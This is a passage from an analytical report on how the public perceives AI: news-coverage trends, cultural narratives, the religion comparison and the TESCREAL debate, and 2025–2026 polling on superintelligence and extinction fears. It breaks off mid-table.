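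Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but his writing also attracted people who wanted to build it. Warning that a technology will be immensely powerful also makes it appealing to people who think they can handle the power. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term that usually means something like human-level AI.

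### Thirty years of one newspaper

Many Americans who never attended a summit read about AI in the news. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined more than three million articles that the New York Times published between 1986 and mid-2016. They kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated how much each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

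Fast and Horvitz's list had separate entries for a good singularity, which might bring immortality, and a bad one, in which machines replace or kill people. It also had an entry for loss of control, which they illustrated with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and with the film *Ex Machina*. Films had therefore shaped this category before Fast and Horvitz used it to study the news.

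Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last few years of the study. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew, as did hopes for AI in medicine. In 2010–2015, the subject keywords most closely associated with AI included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "empathy".

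The tripling should be treated with some care because mentions of loss of control were rare throughout. The workers found only 231 in thirty years, in less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs. A label needed only one worker's vote. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the correct cases. If mistakes were equally common in every year, the trend could still be real, but the exact multiple is doubtful.

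Regular readers' exposure to the fear probably grew more than its share of AI articles did, because the number of AI articles was also growing. If AI's share of the newspaper had doubled while the share of AI articles mentioning the fear tripled, readers would have come across it six times as often.

Fast and Horvitz note that the rise in coverage followed a front-page story about a scientific meeting on the long-term future of AI, though they don't claim to know what caused the rise. Horvitz had chaired the panel behind that meeting. Scientists can put a fear in the news even when they discuss it in order to calm or study it.

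### Hopes and fears in stories

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then researchers at Cambridge, did something similar for the imagination. In 2019 they published a survey of 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer, perhaps forever | Ceasing to be human in the process |
| A life free of work | Becoming obsolete |
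| Machines that satisfy every desire | Preferring machines to other people |
| Power over enemies | An uprising by the machines |

Each fear is its paired hope taken too far. The servant that frees us from work also makes us unnecessary, and the weapon that defeats our enemies may turn on us. Only the last fear clearly requires machines that can overpower people. The method shows that these themes recur in well-known stories, but not how common they are in everything people read and watch.

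Cave and Dihal, with their colleague Kate Coughlan, then presented the eight narratives to a representative sample of more than a thousand people in the UK. Six caused more concern than excitement. The other two were about AI making life easier and making it longer. About a quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots, and films are a likelier source of that idea than anything they would have used at home.

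### What the counts leave out

The British respondents were mostly worried, while the New York Times had been mostly optimistic for three decades. The studies covered different countries and questions, so their findings don't contradict each other. But they give reason to doubt that people simply absorb the tone of the news. A reader may skip an article, disbelieve it, or remember only an alarming sentence from an optimistic one.

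Films might matter more. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), 58 per cent of respondents in one survey said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19 per cent had seen none of several films about AI. But these figures don't show how many people believe what the films depict.

To address this problem, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise fears of losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear rose there as it had in the newspaper. This is better than assuming that readers agree with journalists, but people who post about AI are unusual, and the newspaper may not have influenced them. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking both warned about AI in 2014, and journalists and Reddit users could have been reacting separately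 to those warnings. Editors also choose stories that they think already interest their readers, so public worry may cause coverage as well as follow it.

These studies are now dated. The newspaper sample ends six years before ChatGPT, when few readers had talked to a capable AI system. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a later study that scored newspaper headlines for anxiety before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that both coverage and negative feeling had increased. The old ratio of optimism to pessimism is therefore a poor guide to the news of 2026. Freire, Nahon and colleagues write in a recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing AI as nearly human or superhuman. That is plausible, but establishing it takes evidence about the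 audience, such as polls that ask people what they believe, rather than counts of stories.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

Other researchers have studied the believers. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, noticed that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were telling a story similar to those in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements in that writing: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies in which to live there.

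In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil offer a counterpart to each. They attribute our alienation to bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. The heavenly world is a virtual one that we enter by "uploading", or copying our minds into machines. Some of these writers expect a resurrection, in which future computers simulate the dead so exactly that the copies count as the original people. They think evolution makes all this inevitable, much as the ancient writers thought God's plan did. Kurzweil openly called his own work a "spiritual quest".

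In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also follows these ideas into popular culture. Rolling Stone profiled Kurzweil in February 2009, and the Chicago Tribune soon quoted the profile. The Rolling Stone writer did not share Kurzweil's views and quoted several people who opposed them. That year *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, was one of 24 films that the Tribeca Film Festival accepted from more than 2,200. Novelists took up the ideas without the optimism. In one of Charles Stross's books, selfish machines use uploaded human minds as money. Geraci thinks that even hostile fiction helps to spread the idea by making it familiar.

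Geraci also says that Western beliefs about intelligent machines result from Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse, and he compares the West with Japan. In Shinto, both natural and manufactured objects have sacred power, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for robots when Japanese factories first introduced them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Geraci thinks this religious background helps explain why people in Japan have welcomed robots into public life.

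The resemblance is real, but the causal claim is harder to accept. Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, including their industries and their films. People of every religion would also prefer not to die, so Kurzweil might have arrived at a story about immortality without inheriting it. It would help to check whether, within one country, people with an apocalyptic upbringing are more likely to expect a singularity. The religious comparison also fits some believers much better than others. Turing told his radio audience to expect machines to take control but promised no heaven, and Good eventually expected extinction with no salvation.

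Ali (2019) builds on Geraci and argues that any account of these apocalyptic themes must also consider race. The religion scholar Beth Singler, whom Louis Brickell interviewed for *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, has described AI enthusiasts who laugh at the idea that religion can teach them anything about technology, yet constantly talk about prophets and salvation. Their vocabulary is good evidence that they have borrowed from religion, but weaker evidence of what they believe, because people often use words without meaning them literally.

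### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are true. In the 1990s the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into an obligation. Somebody announces that the technology could do something valuable. If enough people find this credible, funders set money aside, and researchers describe their work in terms of the promise to get some of it. Competitors see the funding and decide that staying out is risky. Eventually the researchers have to deliver what was once only a possibility, and a company that doubts the promise has to explain itself to its investors.

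Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the usual example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Chip makers planned for the next doubling because they expected their rivals to achieve it, and their plans helped to make it happen. Vinge described the same pressure when he said that a law against automation would only ensure that somebody else automated first.

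John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal to fund a summer workshop. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender says the term has been marketing from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that it lumps together unrelated technologies, such as protein prediction and chess programs, so that the success of one makes the rest seem more credible. She also thinks that scientists who speak of thinking machines take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

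She is right that one label covers very different systems, but her point is weaker for the general models of 2026, because a single one can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Scientists wrote the 1955 proposal to raise money, but that is the purpose of most scientific proposals, including those that turn out to be right.

Promises about AI can lose their influence when people notice that nobody has delivered. Complaints in the New York Times about AI's lack of progress were most common in 1988, at the start of an "AI winter", when investors had lost faith in the field.

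The sociology of expectations makes it harder to separate whether a forecast is true from the effects of believing it. If investors spend hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect human-level AI, they make it more likely. But their belief can speed up its development only if human-level AI is possible.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a more specific claim about who made the promise. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements or beliefs that they think belong together, and they published the full argument the next year:

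- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies, minds and lifespans.
- Extropianism was an early form of organised transhumanism, devoted to endless progress.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism expects humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe.
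- Rationalism is a community, centred on the forum LessWrong, that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism treats improving the distant future as a key moral priority.

Torres set out the idea in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig. The article describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and a utopia among the stars as its goal. Torres places people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up in the same family, because both groups imagine this utopia and disagree mainly about whether AI will bring it or destroy it. Torres grants that companies like Google and Microsoft want profits, but thinks the ideology is just as important in explaining why anyone is trying to build AGI.

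DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says in its summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind this goal come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres say that the movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those who want AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability. Part of their evidence is that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also cite later writing, such as a passage in which Bostrom lists among the existential risks that humanity might evolve to be more fertile but less intelligent.

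They also argue in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers cannot properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety, as they can a system with a definite application. This objection is equally serious whether or not transhumanism influenced the people building AGI.

Critics mostly object to the bundling. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is in the eye of the beholder, and that powerful people with dangerous ideas are a good reason to be upset. *Against Contractionism*, in Mindplex Magazine, objects that the label assigns the worst views of any believer to everyone in the bundle. The website Globaia cautions in its summary of the paper that not everyone in these movements holds all the views,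 and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them.

The definition makes this problem worse. Torres applies the label "TESCREAList" to anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies, but also describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism. Someone who accepts one of these four is therefore likely to count as linked to two.

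The most detailed reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Brennan, a rationalist writer. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon be very strange. They compare this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But people who share these assumptions don't necessarily share a creed. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also told Religion News Service that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Torres includes under the label, expects AI to transform the world roughly as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make us immortal.

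Brennan and Torres also disagree about what moves people's moral concern. Torres blames longtermism, arguing that if trillions of future people matter as much as those alive now, preventing extinction can seem to justify neglecting or even harming living people. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is factual. Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about future generations. Brennan seems mostly right, since a person who cares only about people alive now still has good reason to fear a disaster that would kill them all. Views about future generations matter more when the probability of disaster is tiny, which is also when the problem of fanaticism arises.

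The thesis is partly persuasive as an explanation of the race to build AGI. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is good evidence that the movement influenced the founding of OpenAI, and some of Anthropic's early funding came from people associated with effective altruism. But in 1955, decades before most of the seven movements existed, McCarthy and his colleagues already wanted machines to simulate every feature of intelligence. A company's founding beliefs also may not explain why it continues, since a product that earns billions gives people with no interest in space colonization a reason to build the next one.

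### From a belief's origin to its truth

In Religion News Service's article, Torres calls TESCREAL a "secular religion". Sammons (2026) makes the same charge in a Catholic magazine article, *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, calling the movement an "ape of Catholicism". Andreessen, supposedly a member of the movement, has accused the people who warn of extinction of belonging to an "apocalypse cult". These comparisons don't show that the forecast is false, though readers may easily conclude that it is. That would follow only if beliefs that resemble religious ones were false, which Sammons can hardly accept, since his complaint is that this is the wrong religion.

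The premise also fails for non-religious reasons. A large nuclear war would resemble the Book of Revelation, with fire from the sky and the death of much of humanity, but the resemblance doesn't make the missiles less real. Whether machines will surpass us depends on matters such as whether AI research keeps getting harder, not on ancient texts.

Rejecting a claim because its origin is suspect leaves the same gap. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed some of the basic methods of modern statistics, but nobody rejects correlation coefficients because of his eugenics. Likewise, the intellectual ancestry that Gebru and Torres trace can't refute a forecast about machines.

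If religious ancestry refuted a view, it would also refute the views of the critics who make this argument. Torres grew up in an evangelical church, says that transhumanism once filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now describes themself as an "ardent apostate". *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' rhetoric to twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and the millennium.

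Where a belief came from can be a good reason to give it less weight as evidence. Suppose you think superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this century, and then learn that an engineer you respect expects it. If 60 per cent of engineers like her would expect it if it were coming, and 20 per cent would if it were not, your estimate should rise to 25 per cent. But if a longing for immortality would lead 60 per cent of them to expect it either way, her belief is not evidence, and your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should not fall to zero, because her motive for expecting superintelligence is not evidence against it.

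This kind of doubt applies more strongly to the hopeful forecasts. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and wants to live indefinitely, so his readers have reason to check his predicted dates carefully. Wishful thinking explains Yudkowsky much less well, because he began by hoping for a singularity and came to expect that it would kill everyone. He might have other motives, since it can be gratifying to think that one's work will decide the fate of the world. Social pressure can also make agreement weaker evidence. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. This community clearly tolerates disagreement about what to do, but someone who thought the whole subject was silly would probably stop going, and nobody would then count their opinion.

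The history of an idea is more relevant to judging its values than its predictions. Eugenicists ranked people by a narrow notion of intelligence and used the ranking to decide whose children the world needed. When someone now argues that the future should belong to more intelligent minds, it is reasonable to ask what they mean by intelligence and what would happen to people who have less of it.

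## What the public expects and what it fears

Many pollsters who survey beliefs about AI now use online panels of volunteers. They weight the answers so the sample matches the country in age, sex, education and similar traits. This corrects for having too few older people in a panel, but it may not correct for having too few people who dislike computers.

### Will machines become more intelligent than people?

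In April 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". 57 per cent thought this likely and 23 per cent unlikely. The question set no deadline, so the majority could include people who expected it by 2030 and people who expected it by 2300.

Some Americans think AI has already surpassed human intelligence. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33 per cent said better, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same. But seven weeks earlier, in a poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) had found that 43 per cent of Americans considered AI's thinking and reasoning worse than that of humans, and 17 per cent considered it better.

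The share choosing "better" nearly doubled between the two polls. Some people may have changed their minds, but the difference in wording probably matters more. One question compared AI with "the average person", while the other compared it with "humans", a word that may make people think of what the cleverest humans can do. Chalmers drew the same distinction.

But respondents did not apply this distinction very consistently. In July they rated AI about as favourably against the average college professor (30 per cent better, 29 per cent worse) as against the average person. They also compared AI with well-known people, and 52 per cent said it thinks better than Donald Trump and 51 per cent better than Joe Biden. These answers partly reflect opinions of the politicians, since Democrats were more likely to say this of Trump, and people in both parties rated AI more favourably against members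 of the other party than against members of their own. Of the well-known people, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was rated ahead of AI. More respondents said that AI thinks better than they do themselves than said it thinks worse.

Respondents rated AI differently for different kinds of thinking. On factual questions, 44 per cent said AI was better than humans and 18 per cent said it was worse. The split was closer on complex reasoning (33 per cent better, 28 per cent worse), and on creativity more people rated AI worse (37 per cent) than better (25 per cent). Many people may therefore have no single answer to whether machines have surpassed us. That is reasonable, because researchers disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity.

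Keeping a question's wording fixed for years creates a different difficulty. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked about a thousand US adults, twice a year, which of several statements about robots they most agree with. The options, listed in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), include that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so, and that they never will. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most AI surveys provide only a snapshot, which makes repeated questions like this one valuable. But the most impressive AI since 2021 has been software, not robots. Someone who thinks a chatbot is more intelligent than she is, but her robot vacuum cleaner is not, has no obvious answer to choose.

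### Never, or within five years

Two surveys from the autumn of 2025 seem to contradict each other. In late October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults to rate five predictions about AI, and 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Three weeks earlier, the consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five years.

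The contradiction is smaller than it looks. In October, 39 per cent rejected the claim that AI would never surpass us. If the two samples represent the same public, those people could make up most of the 49 per cent who expect superhuman AI soon. Only the remaining 10 per cent of adults would have to hold both views. That is still millions of people, too many for sampling error alone to explain.

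The full set of answers to Yahoo/YouGov helps to explain it:

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
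| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

Every prediction got a majority of "likely" answers, including the hopeful one and the one about the end of humanity. People rated each prediction separately, so they could call both "never surpass" and "can't control" likely. At least 24 per cent must have done so, because 61 and 63 per cent add up to 124. There was no "not sure" option, so respondents with no opinion had to pick a side, and people in that position often agree with whatever they have just read. The "never surpass" prediction also contains two claims, one of which is that AI will keep improving. Someone confident of that might have answered "likely" because of that claim alone.

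People may also have had different things in mind. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines superhuman AI by its performance, as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, such as making scientific discoveries and designing better AI. Someone who thinks intelligence includes understanding can expect such systems and still deny that they will be more intelligent than people. Floridi takes roughly this view, and many Americans may share it. In YouGov's poll for The Economist, 83 per cent agreed with a statement adapted from Pope Leo XIV that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

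The Future of Life Institute's respondents had also read more before they answered. They read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could be quick, "potentially within months or even weeks". They then chose from eight answers, of which six implied that superhuman AI already existed or would exist some day, one was "never" and one was "not sure". All of this encourages people to think about when superhuman AI will arrive rather than whether it will.

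The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in its summary of the survey it criticises companies for "racing" to superhuman AI. Its position is a reason to read its questions carefully, but not to assume that it misreported the answers. The description respondents read mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. They had also just read that many researchers believe in something close to Good's intelligence explosion, yet Bryson Gillette reports that few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

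The institute could have measured the effect of its description by withholding it from a random half of the sample. Yahoo/YouGov ran this kind of test on another subject in the same October survey. Half the respondents read a sentence from Trump praising the White House's new ballroom project before they said whether they approved of demolishing the East Wing. Approval was 26 per cent in both halves. People had presumably made up their minds about Trump already. Far fewer have a settled opinion about superhuman AI, so a paragraph of description could matter much more.

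Together, these polls suggest that most Americans think machines will probably surpass people at many or most kinds of intellectual work. They don't show that most Americans believe this firmly. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the opinion probably doesn't guide how people live.

### The public's forecast for 2026

The expectation predates ChatGPT. *High-level machine intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans. It defines the term in its title as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Respondents' median estimates of the probability that such machines would exist were 54 per cent by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068.

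Zhang and Dafoe then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2026. Researchers who answered a similar question in 2016 had put the 50 per cent point at 2061, though their question was about machines that outdo all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this stricter definition could explain the 35-year gap.

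By the end of 2026 machines had not met the public's definition, which requires them to do almost all economically relevant tasks, including nursing, cooking and laying bricks. The forecast gave even odds, so this does not refute it. If anything, ordinary people now look less naive about the pace of AI than they did in 2019.

Respondents may not have had good reasons for their answers, however. A median of 54 per cent is close to what people would say if they had no idea and picked a number near the middle. In a pilot survey a year earlier, Zhang and Dafoe had asked a different group about AI as capable as an average human. That should arrive sooner than machines that beat the median human at almost everything, but the pilot group gave it a slightly lower probability, 44 per cent within ten years. The comparison is rough because the groups came from different sources, but it suggests that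 respondents were reacting to a general idea of very clever machines and paid little attention to the definition.

Later surveys have also found people expecting human-level AI fairly soon. The polling firm Public First found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 per cent a year earlier. In another Public First survey, British respondents on average expected it to do so between 2023 and 2029. This would be one of the largest events in history, but respondents were presumably still paying into their pensions, so they may not have held this expectation firmly.

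### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters repeatedly asked about human extinction in September 2026, a month in which an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger and several industry leaders called for slower development. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters.

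The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38 per cent of US adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Other polls suggest that far fewer people are afraid. In late May and early June, a YouGov poll for The Economist asked people whether they agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The statement was adapted from Yudkowsky but did not name him, and 22 per cent agreed while 50 per cent disagreed. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters the same week and found that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI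 (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI came fifth with 16 per cent, behind nuclear war (55), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22).

| Poll | What people thought or felt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
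| YouGov for The Economist, May–June 2026 | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
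| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The wording of these questions differs too much for the table to show a rise in fear over time. Respondents can tell Quinnipiac they are somewhat concerned that AI *could potentially* threaten survival while thinking that it almost certainly won't. Yudkowsky's statement is much harder to agree with. Anybody who thinks a few people would survive should disagree with it, and so should somebody who gives it a 40 per cent chance of being true, although that person is very afraid by any normal standard. On the question about causes of extinction, a respondent who fears AI very much could still leave it out if she fears nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more.

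"Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct". Some of the 53 per cent in the Yahoo/YouGov poll may have meant that AI would ruin what is good about people, not that it would kill them all.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer, and it shows much smaller changes. Reuters's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September figure alone has a margin of error of three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53 per cent in September). There is better evidence of an increase during 2025. YouGov found more people concerned about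 AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, when the figure was 37 per cent.

Fear of extinction also predates the recent warnings. In 2018, 12 per cent of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents said high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. A further 22 per cent expected it to be harmful on balance, while 5 per cent thought it would be extremely good.

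### More ordinary fears

Most people worry more about other harms from AI than about it "going rogue". Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64 per cent were worried about job loss, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation, the only harms that worried a majority. More people also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than AI "going rogue".

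Even counting everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", Anthropic found that fewer than half were worried about AI going rogue. Quinnipiac later found 73 per cent concerned about human survival. Events in the months between the two surveys may explain part of the difference, but the format probably explains more. People looking at a list of 20 harms can pass over the remote ones, whereas people asked directly about human survival have to answer.

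Independent pollsters have found much the same order of concerns as Anthropic, which sells AI and might prefer a public that worries about jobs to one that worries about its models escaping. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, which is more reliable than using volunteers. Sixty-nine per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy over the next ten years, 61 per cent on children's safety online and 58 per cent on jobs. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, but 41 per cent were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

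The public is hopeful about some uses of AI, such as medical research. In an earlier round of the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research and 16 per cent expected AI to harm it. In Anthropic's survey, curing diseases was the most popular hope, and 48 per cent put it among their top three.

Most of the leading fears, such as those about misinformation and privacy, would remain if machines never surpassed us. The second fear on Anthropic's list, dependence on AI, would also remain. This fear resembles Weizenbaum's worry about giving up human judgment, and it doesn't seem to come mainly from experience. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence said losing AI tomorrow would seriously disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

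Even when people fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, they often fear what other people will do with it. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. A respondent could therefore say she is very concerned about human survival while thinking of a dictator or a terrorist, without expecting AI to surpass human intelligence.

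### Fear that doesn't set priorities

Most American voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't rank it among their top political issues, though believing a disaster is likely should make preventing it a priority. The Argument asked respondents whether AI was likely to cause extinction and which two political issues mattered most to them. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two.

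On these figures, people who say AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top political issue. About 2 per cent of voters must both think extinction likely and name AI (27 minus 25), which is about 7 per cent of those who think extinction likely. The other 4 per cent who name AI come from the remaining 73 per cent of voters, or about 5 per cent of that group. Rounding could account for the whole difference.

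Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see the effects of AI in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. This may be right, but it is also possible that many people don't fully believe their own answer. Saying "likely" to a pollster is easy, and very different from expecting your children to die. Voters may also leave AI off the list because they think politicians can do something about prices but nothing about superintelligence, even if they take the danger seriously.

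When pollsters raise the subject, though, large majorities want more caution. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 also wanted AI kept under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support for stopping or pausing development depends on the options pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development, 48 per cent preferred the pause and 31 per cent preferred to continue.

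People can want this caution without expecting extinction. In YouGov's poll for The Economist, 65 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22 per cent agreed with Yudkowsky's statement that superintelligence would kill everyone. So at least 43 per cent of adults, or two-thirds of those who think AI is moving too fast, hold that view without agreeing with him. Some of them may fear a smaller disaster, and others may just be worried about their jobs.

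### Are the people who expect it the people who fear it?

There is little direct evidence on whether people who expect machines to surpass us are more afraid of AI than people who don't. Several pollsters have asked the same respondents about both, but they usually break down the answers by age, sex and party instead of reporting how the two are related.

The overall percentages can't show whether the people who expect AI to surpass us are also the ones who fear it. In Yahoo/YouGov's poll, 39 per cent rejected the claim that AI would never surpass us, and 53 per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity. If everyone in the 39 per cent feared destruction, the other 14 per cent who feared it would come from the remaining 61 per cent, so 100 per cent of the first group and 23 per cent of the second would be afraid. But the same totals would result if nobody in the 39 per cent was afraid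 and 87 per cent of the others were. They would also result if there were no link, with 53 per cent of each group afraid.

At least 14 per cent of respondents said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably destroy humanity. Taken at face value, these answers mean that about one American adult in seven has a fear of destruction that doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than we are, though some respondents surely answered carelessly. The two answers can be consistent because, as Wiener pointed out, a mediocre machine in charge of nuclear weapons could destroy humanity.

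Zhang and Dafoe also asked about both beliefs, but the strong correlation they report, 0.69, is between how good or bad people expected high-level machine intelligence to be and whether they supported developing it. People who expected harm tended to oppose the technology. Zhang and Dafoe also began the question about harm by asking everyone to suppose that such machines could exist one day. That is a sensible way to find out what sceptics think would happen, but it sets aside the doubt that might have kept them calm.

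The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by how many of 16 questions about AI's current abilities they answered correctly:

| Score | Share of sample | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 65% |
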